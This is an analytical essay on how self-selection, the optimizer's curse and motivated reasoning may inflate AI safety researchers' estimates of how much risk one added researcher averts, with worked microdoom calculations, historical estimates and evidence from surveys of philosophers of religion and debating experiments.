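# How selection and motivated reasoning bias AI safety researchers' estimates of their field's value

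## What is being estimated, and on what evidence

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and to keep capable systems from doing large-scale harm. It includes technical work on how to train, test and monitor AI models and, under a wider definition, policy and governance. Many people in the field believe that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The field is small. A count from September 2025 found about 600 people in technical roles and 500 in other roles at 113 organizations.

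Few people work on AI safety, and the outcome they are trying to prevent is very bad, so students choosing a career and donors choosing a cause want to know how much one more researcher would lower the risk. People have offered numerical answers since at least 2009, but most of these people worked in the field or were deciding whether to join it, so self-selection and motivated reasoning may have biased their answers. Self-selection occurs when people who rate a field highly are more likely to join it, stay in it and answer surveys about it. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants to be true, usually without noticing. Neither proves an estimate wrong, but both can distort estimates more when the evidence is consistent with a wide range of numbers, and here that range is very wide.

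### Four factors

Marginal risk reduction is how much adding one researcher, or one researcher-year, to the current field lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. It depends on four quantities.

Baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the field stays at its present size. It limits how much risk additional safety work can remove. Tractability is the share of that risk which a given increase in safety work would remove. People often state it per doubling of the field, so "5 percent per doubling" means that twice as many researchers would reduce a 20 percent risk to 19 percent. Field size matters because a newcomer is a proportionally larger addition to a group of 100 than to a group of 10,000. Replaceability is how much of a researcher's work someone else would have done if that researcher had not joined. A researcher who takes a job that an equally good runner-up would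 have filled changes very little, even if the job is important.

Write P for baseline risk, T for the share removed per doubling, n for the number of people in the field and r for replaceability, which runs from 0 (nobody else would have done the work) to 1 (someone equally good certainly would). Then, roughly:

marginal risk reduction = P × T × (1 − r) ÷ (0.693 × n)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It appears because adding one person to a field of n people is about 1/(0.693 × n) of a doubling, or 1/762 in a field of 1,100. If the baseline risk is 20 percent and tractability is 5 percent per doubling, a full doubling removes 5 percent of that risk, which is one percentage point. The newcomer removes 1/762 of that point, or about 13 chances in a million, before any deduction for replaceability.

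Because the numbers are this small, some people in the field use the microdoom, a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe. The newcomer in the example averts 13 of them. "Absolute" means that a fall from 20 to 19 percent and a fall from 70 to 69 percent both count as 10,000 microdooms. With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom corresponds to 8,000 expected lives. At $5,000 a life, roughly what the most effective global health charities need to save one, averting one microdoom would be worth $40 million.

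The unit lets two people with very different estimates of how many humans will ever live compare their views of what a researcher achieves. But it can hide a disagreement about whether the danger will come back after the next ten years. If it does, the risk a researcher averts during those years does not count in full.

### The 2023 calculation

A calculation from 2023 put a whole career into microdooms. Its author imagined an ideal safety workforce of N people that would lower the risk by an absolute amount A, and assumed that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so that each new person adds less than the one before. A formula that fits this description, and reproduces the result, gives n researchers a total risk reduction of:

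A × ln(n) ÷ ln(N)

The author set A at 20 percentage points and N at 100,000, for a field that then had about 350 people. Going from 350 to 351 people adds 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000). The logarithms are 0.00285 and 11.5, so the result is 0.0000496, which means one more career averts a little over 49 microdooms.

That is nearly four times the 13 of the earlier example, mostly because the 2023 model assumes a field of 350 people rather than 1,100. With 1,100 people, the 2023 formula gives 16. The two assume similar benefits from safety research, with each doubling of the field removing 1.2 percentage points of risk in the 2023 model and 1.0 in the earlier example. The size of the ideal workforce sounds like the most speculative input, but it has little effect on the result. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million people lowers the original 49 only to 35.

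The formula also implies that the 350 people already at work had cut the risk by about ten percentage points, half of what 100,000 people would achieve. Anyone who doubts that the field had achieved anything close to that by 2023 has reason to doubt the figure of 49 as well, because both numbers come from the same curve.

The author tried other curves, including a linear one in which growth from 350 to 10,000 people removes ten percentage points of risk in equal steps, and one more career averts about 10 microdooms. Over the same range, the logarithmic curve removes only about six points in total, but its next researcher averts nearly five times as much risk as in the linear version. So a person can be more optimistic about what a large field would achieve and less optimistic about the next recruit. Choosing between the curves means guessing how research works, and neither curve is based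 on data.

A further version allowed for differences between people. The author credited the existing 350 with lowering the risk by ten percentage points and assumed that a tenth of them produce 90 percent of the impact. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, the person at the 90th percentile 269, and the mean is 286. The mean is ten points divided by 350, so it measures an average share of the credit for what the field has done. On the logarithmic curve, that share is almost six times the effect of adding one more person. Insiders who estimate their own part in the field's achievements will therefore arrive at the larger number without exaggerating anything.

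### How far each input moves the result

The table changes one input at a time in the per-doubling example (20 percent baseline risk, 5 percent per doubling, 1,100 people, no replaceability).

| Change to the example | Microdooms per added researcher |
|---|---|
| No change | 13 |
| Baseline risk of 3% | 2 |
| Baseline risk of 0.38% | 0.25 |
| Tractability of 10% per doubling | 26 |
| Tractability of 1% per doubling | 2.6 |
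| Field of 350 people | 41 |
| Field of 5,000 people | 2.9 |
| Replaceability of 70% | 3.9 |

The two lower values for baseline risk are median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, from a tournament whose results came out in 2023. Specialists gave 3 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on resolved questions, gave 0.38 percent. Lowering the baseline risk from 20 percent to the superforecasters' figure divides the estimated value of a researcher by more than 50.

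Tractability in the formula can also be zero or negative. Some critics inside the field think much past safety research made AI products easier to sell and so sped up the development that safety researchers fear. Someone who gives 90 percent odds to a 10 percent reduction in risk per doubling, and 10 percent odds to an equal increase, should enter 8 percent for tractability. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, chose more pessimistic defaults for a small AI safety project in its cost-effectiveness model: a 96.4 percent chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 30 percent chance that it is harmful.

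The size of the field may become harder to define if AI systems take over part of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A human newcomer could then account for a smaller share of the total effort. A newcomer who directs many AI systems could also contribute far more than one person does now.

### Where the inputs came from

In October 2009 Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Wood, 2009, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*), gave a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. The institute, a nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-produced the conference. Her talk was titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation" (MIRI, *Singularity Summit*). According to The New Atlantis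 (2009), she put the risk from AI at 7 percent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, and concluded that people should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

People later disputed what she had said about money. A reader transcribed the passage in a discussion of a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011). In this transcript, Salamon values half a day of someone's time at around 800 lives and then says, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." The reader added that the slide on screen made the same point. If she was counting only the 7 billion people then alive, 800 lives are 0.11 microdooms, and a working year of 500 half-days comes to about 57 microdooms, which is more than the 2023 model gives for a whole career.

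In 2013 a critic of the institute summarized this as eight lives saved per dollar donated to MIRI and presented the phrase as a quotation from Salamon. Her defenders called it a misquotation, arguing that she had been estimating the value of getting advanced AI right by any means, not the value of a donation to one institute. They also pointed out that she had told the audience not to trust the calculation too much.

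They are right about the wording, since the transcript contains no such sentence. But 800 lives per $100 is eight lives per dollar, and according to The New Atlantis, Salamon did end by recommending the institute. She had also told the audience that the bargain seemed robust, and that a slower arrival of advanced AI might lower the figure by a factor of ten. She later withdrew the claim of robustness, writing that the issue looked more complicated to her than in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation does had fallen, though it was still high, and that she would not call a particular calculation robust. This doesn't show that her salary shaped her numbers, but she was an employee who multiplied rough guesses and ended up advising people to fund her employer, and nothing in the evidence could have forced her to a lower figure.

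People who were still outside the field made similarly high estimates. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes a model that a few participants made one evening at a rationality workshop. They supposed that a single AI researcher, picked at random from all AI researchers, will have the insight that leads to the first powerful AI, and that humanity survives if and only if this person takes safety seriously. They guessed that 100 good papers in the right journals would win over 30 percent of researchers, that each paper would cost $100,000, and that the risk from AI was 10 percent. Each dollar then reduces the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000), or three in a billion. The article converts this to "a little over two" lives per dollar, but the correct figure for the 7 billion people it counts is 21.

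The author found the result suspiciously large and looked for something that would cut it a thousandfold. Finding nothing, the author resolved to write about AI safety and to give money to the institute if they became rich. One commenter objected that caring about safety does not make a researcher able to build a safe system, which may need quite different methods. Another pointed out that commercial or military competition favors whoever takes the least care, so the winner of the race is not a random draw. A third stressed that the institute did not endorse the model. The author accepted that the simplifications led to an overestimate but did not think it was off by orders of magnitude.

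Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author were more cautious in an interactive tool they made for the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose among large global problems. Users enter their own estimates of the total existential risk from highly capable AI (allowing for all the safety work that people will do), the size of the safety community by the time such systems arrive, and the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling the effort would avert. The pair expected the answer to be right within a few orders of magnitude. As a low bar for comparison, they suggested that if a career has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, or 0.0001 microdooms, there are probably better things to do.

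One early user complained that he had started out confused about one number and was now confused about two. The co-author replied that they found it easier to form an intuition about the parts than about the whole. That is a fair reason to break a problem up, but the estimates of the parts still rested on intuition.

*The impact you might have working on AI safety* models the problem differently, as a race between the date on which someone builds a dangerous AI and the date on which researchers solve alignment. The user enters a probability distribution for each date. A new researcher speeds up alignment work by a small factor, calculated by multiplying their organization's share of all progress by how much they speed up that organization. For example, if the organization produces 5 percent of progress and the researcher makes it 2 percent faster, the whole field speeds up by 0.1 percent.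 The value of the career is the resulting fall in the probability that the dangerous AI comes first.

This model needs a forecast of when researchers will solve alignment instead of a figure for risk reduction per doubling, and the forecast is no easier to check. The author admits to not having a very informed opinion about the inputs, and says in a footnote that if one person did not take a job, someone else would usually do it slightly worse. If so, replaceability is close to 1, and only the small difference in quality counts.

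### The 2026 student calculation

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania was choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship, with a plan to donate the profits. The student built a calculator and tried to keep every assumption modest. The student set baseline risk at 0.75 percent and replaceability at 70 percent, and assumed that a new graduate would have 3.6 working years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in every area). At a junior's rate of output, those years equaled 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.

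The only estimate of tractability the student found was 5 to 10 percent per doubling of research effort, from a comment on an online forum. The student used 5 percent, but conceded that nobody had measured tractability and that the number had to be made up for the time being.

With these inputs, the per-doubling formula gives a few hundredths of a microdoom for the entire career. The student still concluded that the career was worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The figure is so large because the calculation counts about 90 billion present and future people as being at stake.

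In May 2026 the student published a correction. The student had attributed the 0.75 percent figure to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member of the group wrote in to say that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25 percent. A forecast that the student had dated to January 2026 did not exist. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could not say where the 0.75 percent had come from. The student now stands by the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

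Replacing 0.75 percent with 25 percent multiplies the result by 33 and brings it to around one microdoom. The mistake had therefore made the career look less valuable, the opposite of what one would expect from someone looking for reasons to join. It also went unnoticed until someone from the group happened to read the post. Even an error of that size did not make the answer look odd, because nobody knows what range of answers is normal.

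The treatment of replaceability has a different weakness. According to figures from MATS, a large training program for the field, applications were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers was growing 1.25-fold. The student cited this as evidence that a new researcher is not fully replaceable. The gap could mean that suitable people are scarce, but it could just as well mean that someone nearly as good is waiting for every junior post.

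### What evidence could settle

The four factors differ in how precisely evidence could determine them. Anyone can count the people in the field, although excluding non-technical roles lowers the total from 1,100 to 600 and nearly doubles the estimated value of a recruit. Researchers could in principle study replaceability by following up the runners-up for safety jobs, to see what they did instead and what the people hired did that the runners-up would not have done. Baseline risk has at least been forecast many times, but the reliability of those forecasts is disputed. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues the claim in its title and observes that the AI safety community relies heavily on such numbers.

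Nobody has measured tractability, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it directly. A catastrophe of this kind happens once or not at all, so there are no past outcomes to compare with the size of the field, and nobody can rerun the world with 2,200 safety researchers instead of 1,100. Researchers can observe proxies such as published papers, test results and the safety methods that AI companies adopt, but converting these into a change in the probability of catastrophe takes another such judgment. Every calculation since 2009 has had to use a judgment of this sort instead of a measurement, and this is the step most open to bias.

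Several modest biases can together change the estimate a lot. The per-doubling example with replaceability at 50 percent gives 6.6 microdooms. An enthusiast might put baseline risk at 30 percent instead of 20, tractability at 7.5 percent instead of 5, the field at 733 people instead of 1,100 and replaceability at 25 percent. Each change raises the estimate by a factor of 1.5, and a reasonable person could defend any of them. Together they raise it to 33 microdooms. A skeptic whose four choices each lower the estimate by the same factor would get 1.3.

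## How choosing the career filters the estimates

The enthusiast and the skeptic in the last example both reasoned honestly from the same evidence, but the enthusiast has more reason to apply for a job in AI safety. If many people do a similar calculation and those who get high estimates join, a survey of the field will overestimate its value even if every member reasoned honestly.

### A field of honest people

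Suppose the true value of an added researcher is 1 microdoom. Everyone who considers the career makes an honest estimate that misses the truth by a random factor. Each estimate is a product of several guesses, so the errors multiply and are naturally measured in powers of ten. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one power of ten, about two thirds of people will estimate between 0.1 and 10 microdooms, and overestimates will be as common as underestimates. Each person joins if their estimate is above 10 microdooms, perhaps because another career would do about that much good.

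Among all the people who consider the career, the geometric mean of the estimates is 1 microdoom, which is exactly right. (A geometric mean averages the powers of ten, so the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10.) About 16 percent of them join. The average for this group comes from a standard result about the upper part of a bell curve:

mean of entrants = m + s × h(z) ÷ q(z), where z = (t − m) ÷ s

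In this calculation, m is the truth, t is the threshold and s is the standard deviation, all in powers of ten. The height of the standard bell curve at z is h(z), and q(z) is the share of the curve above z, where z = (t − m) ÷ s. The average estimate among people who join is m + s × h(z) ÷ q(z). One microdoom is ten to the power 0, so m is 0, while t and s are both 1. Then z is 1, and the average is 0.2420 ÷ 0.1587, or 1.525. Ten to the power 1.525 is about 33, so the people who join believe on average that a researcher averts 33 times as much risk as one really does.

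Better evidence would reduce the errors, but entrants' estimates would still be high. If the standard deviation is half a power of ten and the threshold stays the same, the entrants' geometric mean is about 15. It can't fall below 10, because nobody with a lower estimate joins. The share of people considering the career who enter it falls from 16 percent to 2.3 percent.

The table adds two cases in which the truth itself is different.

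| True value (microdooms) | Standard deviation of errors (powers of ten) | Share who join | Geometric mean of entrants (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3% | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 63 |

If estimates are off by a factor of ten, raising the true value a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 microdooms, raises the survey result less than threefold, from 24 to 63. The survey result mostly reflects how high an estimate people need before they join the field. The share of people who join depends much more strongly on the true value, but calculating it requires counting the people who seriously considered the career and turned it down, which is hard to do.

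Surveying more entrants doesn't remove this bias, because the extra respondents have all passed through the same filter. A larger sample reduces only random sampling error. In the first case in the table, a survey of 100 entrants would typically give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 27 to 41 microdooms. With 10,000 entrants, the interval would narrow to between 33 and 34, still far above the true value of 1.

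The filter also makes insiders look more certain than they should. Estimates from everyone who considered the career have a standard deviation of one power of ten, but entrants' estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.45 powers of ten, because people with low estimates did not enter. A reader of the survey might take this agreement as evidence that the question is fairly well understood.

People also take jobs for the salary, the company or the intellectual interest, which weakens the filter. If these other motives vary between people as much as the estimates do, are unrelated to them, and count equally in the decision, the entrants' geometric mean estimate falls from 33 to about 8. Selection would therefore distort a survey less in a field that people join for the money, though its members might have other reasons to bias their answers.

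Cryptocurrency startups are a simpler case of the same selection effect. A crypto trader once remarked that nearly all of their business plans make sense only if bitcoin is going to rise at least fivefold, or has a good enough chance of doing so. Even if everyone who looked at bitcoin had formed an unbiased estimate of its value, the people working at these startups would mostly be those with high estimates. They also talk about bitcoin the most, so anyone who learns about it from experts will hear a biased sample.

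### The optimizer's curse

A closely related effect occurs when one person compares many options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank highest if its estimate is too high. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average.

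The effect shrinks when one option really is better, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* reports that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the person picks the best option 73 percent of the time and should still expect a shortfall of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

Students choosing a career do this kind of ranking. If AI safety, pandemic prevention and global health are equally valuable, and the errors in a student's estimates again have a standard deviation of one power of ten, the field ranked first will look about seven times as good as it is. With 30 equally valuable options, it would look about 110 times as good. A survey of AI safety researchers reaches only the students who ranked AI safety first. The career filter selects among many people's estimates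 of one option, whereas the effect selects among one person's estimates of many options, but in both cases only the high estimates are observed.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) applied the curse to baseline risk by simulating a researcher who examines 100 possible threats to humanity. The threats' true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million, and each tenfold increase in probability makes a threat ten times rarer. The researcher's errors have a standard deviation of two powers of ten, a figure that titotal took from the spread of answers in surveys of forecasters and experts. In the typical run, the threat that ranks highest seems to have about a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity, but its true chance is about 1 in a million. The median overestimate is more than 50,000-fold. An error of that size in baseline risk would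 inflate the estimate of marginal risk reduction by the same factor.

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the inputs. It drops to about 1,000-fold with 10 threats instead of 100, and reducing the standard deviation of the errors by one power of ten divides it by roughly 100. A reader, dan.pandori, objected that titotal had made the real differences between threats too small and the errors too large, and that these choices fully explained the outcome. In reply, titotal reran the model with wider real differences and errors of 1.5 powers of ten, and the median overestimate was still over 100-fold. But no one can measure the real errors, and the spread of people's answers is only a rough guide to how wrong they are. The simulation gives good reason to think the top-ranked threat is probably overrated, but it doesn't show by how much.

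Another reader, Jack_S, argued that the model doesn't describe how concern about AI arose. Several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked threats by probability, and later evidence about AI systems has persuaded specialists in unrelated fields. This is a serious objection, because errors in independent judgments can cancel out. But they cancel out only if people who looked at AI and saw little danger are also counted. In the career model, entrants judge independently, yet all of their estimates are above 10 microdooms.

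Inflated estimates don't by themselves make joining the field a mistake. A third reader, MaxReith, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though it will probably turn out worse than estimated. But people can choose the wrong option when some estimates are much noisier than others. When titotal gave half of the threats errors of one power of ten and the other half errors of two powers of ten, the top threat in the noisier half typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other half, but was really only a quarter as dangerous. Estimates of the value of AI safety research are about as noisy as such estimates get, so a student comparing it with distributing malaria nets should be more suspicious of a high estimate for the research than of a high estimate for the nets.

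### Filters after the career choice

Selection for high estimates continues after people decide to join the field. Employers choose among applicants, and those who are convinced that the work matters will probably seem more motivated in interviews. Among those hired, titotal suggests that people who think the risk is low might later quit out of annoyance with colleagues who think it is high. Survey organizers usually find the remaining researchers through conferences, mailing lists and author lists, where the most committed people are most likely to appear. Finally, people who find the subject important have more reason to take the time to finish a questionnaire about the value of AI safety research.

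A strict filter at any of these points can raise the average estimate a lot. If employers in the first model hired only people whose estimates were above 30 microdooms, the geometric mean of those hired would be about 83. A mild filter has little effect because the people with low estimates have already dropped out. If employers hire everyone who applies, and people above 30 microdooms are twice as likely to answer the survey as those between 10 and 30, the geometric mean of the answers rises from 33 to 44. A survey with a high response rate can still be badly wrong, because most of the distortion may have happened before anyone received the questionnaire.

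The filters may bias estimates in different directions. Someone who finds the danger overwhelming may decide that research can't help and leave for political campaigning, which would lower the average estimate of the danger among those who remain. People's estimates also change after they join the field, for reasons unrelated to selection.

### An attempt to measure the filter

The research group AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of this kind of selection effect in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. According to its *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and within AI, those who expect human-level systems soon are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence. Both groups should therefore give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random.

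The group checked this against published predictions that MIRI had collected. The median researcher working on general intelligence expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Those AI researchers gave dates several decades earlier than people in the "other" category. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the general-intelligence researchers.

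AI Impacts treated these gaps as upper limits on the selection bias. Wishful thinking, underestimating how long projects take, and knowledge that the other groups lacked could also produce early dates. Part of each gap also comes from bias in the other group. When optimists leave a group to join a new field, the group they leave becomes a little too pessimistic, but it is usually much larger than the field, so its average moves less. In the career model, likewise, the people who decide not to join have a geometric mean of about 0.5 microdooms, half the true value, while those who join have a geometric mean 33 times the true value.

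For the years since 2000, the collection had only 13 statements from general-intelligence researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others, and AI Impacts itself called the smaller samples ambiguous. The groups differ in the direction that selection would produce, and technical knowledge alone doesn't easily explain the futurists' early dates. But a gap between two groups doesn't show which of them is wrong. If human-level AI arrives sooner than outsiders expected, people will read the same two-decade gap as proof that the insiders knew more. A bias in predicted dates also doesn't convert into a bias in microdooms.

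### Error or knowledge

AI safety researchers can reply that the model's result depends on assuming that all differences between people are errors. People may instead join because they know more. Someone who has spent a year reading about how AI systems fail has information that a casual observer lacks, and if this information shows that the work is valuable, those who have it will both join and give high estimates. If insiders estimate 33 microdooms and outsiders estimate 1, the true value could be 1 because insiders were selected for their errors, or 33 because outsiders never looked into the matter.

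People who joined societies for the study of flight in the nineteenth century must have been more hopeful about flying machines than most engineers, and they had also thought harder about the problem. They were right that it could be solved. Members of a club for perpetual-motion machines would also have been more hopeful than most engineers and have thought harder about their problem, so an outsider would have had trouble telling from those traits which group was right.

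Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose the model is changed so that people really do differ in how much risk they would avert, and half the variance in their estimates (measured in powers of ten) comes from these differences and half from error. The entrants' estimates still have a geometric mean of 33 microdooms, but the entrants actually avert about 6, compared with 1 for the typical person who considered the career. They are better than average at the work, and their estimates are still nearly six times too high. How much of the gap between entrants and the typical person is real depends on how the variance divides, which a survey of insiders can't measure.

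### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers have argued over the same ambiguity in their own profession. Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* summarizes a large 2009 survey in which 14.6 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward theism and 72.8 percent accepted or leaned toward atheism. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, 72.3 percent accepted or leaned toward theism.

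According to a 2009 post on the blog What's Wrong with the World, the people who have studied the arguments for God in most depth are far more likely to find them convincing. The post's explanation was expertise, which would mean that other philosophers are too confident in atheism. The selection explanation is that religious people are more likely to take up the subject. The argument about AI safety is almost the same, but in philosophy of religion someone has asked the specialists how they came to the subject.

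For *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) ran an anonymous survey asking academic philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject, what they believed and whether their beliefs had changed. Before the final paper came out, Adriano Mannino used early results to test whether selection or expertise better explained why most of these philosophers were theists, in an essay that Skeptic Ink quotes at length. The most common reason for entering the field was to understand a faith the person already had, followed by a sense of religious calling to defend or spread that faith, and then a fascination with religion as part of culture. In the early results, 11.8 percent of respondents had moved to atheism or agnosticism and 8.1 percent to theism. Mannino concluded that the theist majority had been even larger before respondents studied the subject, and that selection explained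 it better than expertise did.

Rasmussen (2022) reports in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?* that 17 respondents (12.2 percent) went from belief to non-belief and 13 (9.4 percent) went the other way. Rasmussen objects that most respondents were theists, so more people could lose their faith than gain one. The 17 came from 85 theists, which is 20 percent. The percentages imply about 139 respondents, so about 54 were not theists, and 13 of 54 is 24 percent. These counts are too small to distinguish the two rates. The figures give no sign that studying philosophy of religion favors atheism, and Mannino was wrong if he took the raw difference to show that it does.

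His main conclusion still holds after the correction. Four more people left theism than adopted it, so changes of mind slightly reduced the theist majority and can't have created it. Most of these philosophers believed in God before they had any relevant expertise. Someone who asked only the specialists and assumed their answer came from their study would be mistaken.

Expertise may still explain some of the pattern, since about a quarter of the non-theists came to believe, and good arguments may have persuaded some of them. But some may have converted first and taken up the subject because of it, which would be another case of the entry filter. And many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they could have known the field well.

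De Cruz's sample was also filtered, because she recruited through a philosophy mailing list and two blogs, where people who had lost their faith and dropped the subject were unlikely to see the invitation. She warns that people often don't know what has influenced them and that philosophers like to think they are guided by argument, so her respondents probably understated the influence of upbringing and personal experience. She still answers "a definite yes" when asking whether such factors shape their views. She gives only a tentative yes on whether this should worry philosophers, because she thinks people with different backgrounds can sometimes reasonably respond to the same evidence in different ways.

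Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, describe a strong filter on who stays in the field. Most religious philosophers at religious institutions would lose their jobs if they changed their minds about God, they write, and some would put their marriages at risk. A philosopher who gives up a theory about the nature of time faces no such risks. Draper and Nichols conducted no survey, and their case that the field is biased rests on psychological experiments with other people. In one of these, by Taber and Lodge, participants chose which arguments to read about gun control and affirmative action, and the best informed picked arguments from their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. If philosophers behave the same way, greater knowledge won't reliably bring a specialist closer to the truth. Draper and Nichols also insist that the vast majority of philosophers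 of religion don't consciously pursue a religious agenda, which is what one would expect if honest people had passed through a filter.

The same test is harder to run in AI safety than in philosophy of religion. Many religious philosophers grew up with their belief, so the belief clearly came before their expertise. A safety researcher is more likely to have first heard of the danger from the field's own books, courses and online forums, and to have learned the arguments and decided to join over the same few months. Asking researchers afterwards what they believed beforehand would not separate these two steps well. Someone would have to record people's estimates when they first consider the career, follow both those who join and those who turn it down, and compare the two groups' first estimates.

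## How belief shifts after people join the field

Selection can bias a field's average estimate of its own value even if no member changes their mind. People also change their minds after they join, when they have reasons to want a high estimate. They have given up other careers for this one, many of their friends probably work in the field, and they often have to explain to strangers why it matters.

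Psychologists call the effect of such wishes on thinking "motivated reasoning". *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the experiments on it and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. In everyday use, and here, "motivated reasoning" means the directional kind.

According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But their wish biases how they build the case. For example, a student who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. The student feels objective and doesn't notice that a different wish would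 have brought different memories to mind.

Evidence therefore limits how far a wish can move a belief. A safety researcher who knows that a count found 1,100 people in the field can't easily believe there are only 100. But the same researcher can estimate tractability at 10 percent per doubling when a less hopeful person would have said 1 percent, because no count or experiment rules out the higher figure.

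People who engage in motivated reasoning sincerely believe their conclusions, so they aren't lying. Their errors lean in one direction, whereas random error is as likely to make an estimate too low as too high. Motivated reasoning also differs from self-selection because it changes what a group's members believe rather than who belongs to the group.

Wanting to be accurate helps only under some conditions. In several experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. This made no difference if they learned they would have to do so only after seeing the information. Wanting to be accurate also didn't help when people had no better method to switch to. Most safety researchers presumably want to be right about the value of their work, but nobody has a reliable method of estimating tractability.

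For years psychologists disagreed about whether wishes affect beliefs. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because these fit what they already believed. Similarly, an AI safety researcher whose estimate of the field's value rises after three years may have talked themselves into it or may have learned something. An experimenter can separate these explanations by assigning roles at random, so that both groups start with the same knowledge on average, and then checking whether their beliefs diverge.

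### The debating tournaments

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The organizers randomly assigned teams to argue for or against each motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debated for an hour. The surveys covered 19 motions and were given just before and just after the debates.

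Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was about the share of British people who saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the probability that teams supporting the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Asking about other rooms kept debaters' confidence in their own skill from affecting their answers. Accurate estimates of both kinds raised their chance of winning a cash prize. Debaters also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

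The two groups of debaters held the same factual beliefs before they knew the motions or their sides. The table shows how far their beliefs differed afterwards.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's case (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 (online only) |
| Donation (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

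Before the debate, the first two gaps are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the gap in donations could be chance. On the factual questions, the side a debater had spent 15 minutes preparing mattered more than the debater's own politics, which produced a gap of 4.6 points.

Hearing opposing arguments for an hour didn't clearly bring the two sides' views closer together, although the experimenters couldn't rule out a modest effect. The debaters had listened, since those in the online tournaments counted on average 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. About 80 percent of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day. Experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted about half as much as those of other debaters, but their confidence shifted just as much.

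Part of the explanation is that debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. Debaters seem to have treated the arguments they thought of as a fair sample, even though they had mostly looked for arguments supporting their own side. A community can have a bias like this even when its members know about it. Judges at the online tournaments, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs.

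Nobody has assigned people to careers in AI safety at random, so applying these results to the field involves a guess. If people's estimates of marginal risk reduction have a standard deviation of one power of ten, as in the model of honest entrants, a quarter of a standard deviation multiplies an estimate by about 1.8. That is the gap between two opposing sides, so a person on one side would differ from a neutral person by a factor of only about 1.3. Earlier laboratory studies found larger effects, averaging 0.87 standard deviations, which would mean a factor of about 7. All these factors are well below the 33-fold overestimate that selection alone produced in that model.

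A career in safety research could shift beliefs much more than a debate does. The debaters knew that their side had been chosen by chance and that they might have to argue the opposite kind of case in the next round, whereas a safety researcher may argue for the same field for ten years. Schwardmann and colleagues leave open how such long-lasting roles affect beliefs, and warn that applying their results to other settings is partly speculation. The size of the shift also varied a lot between motions.

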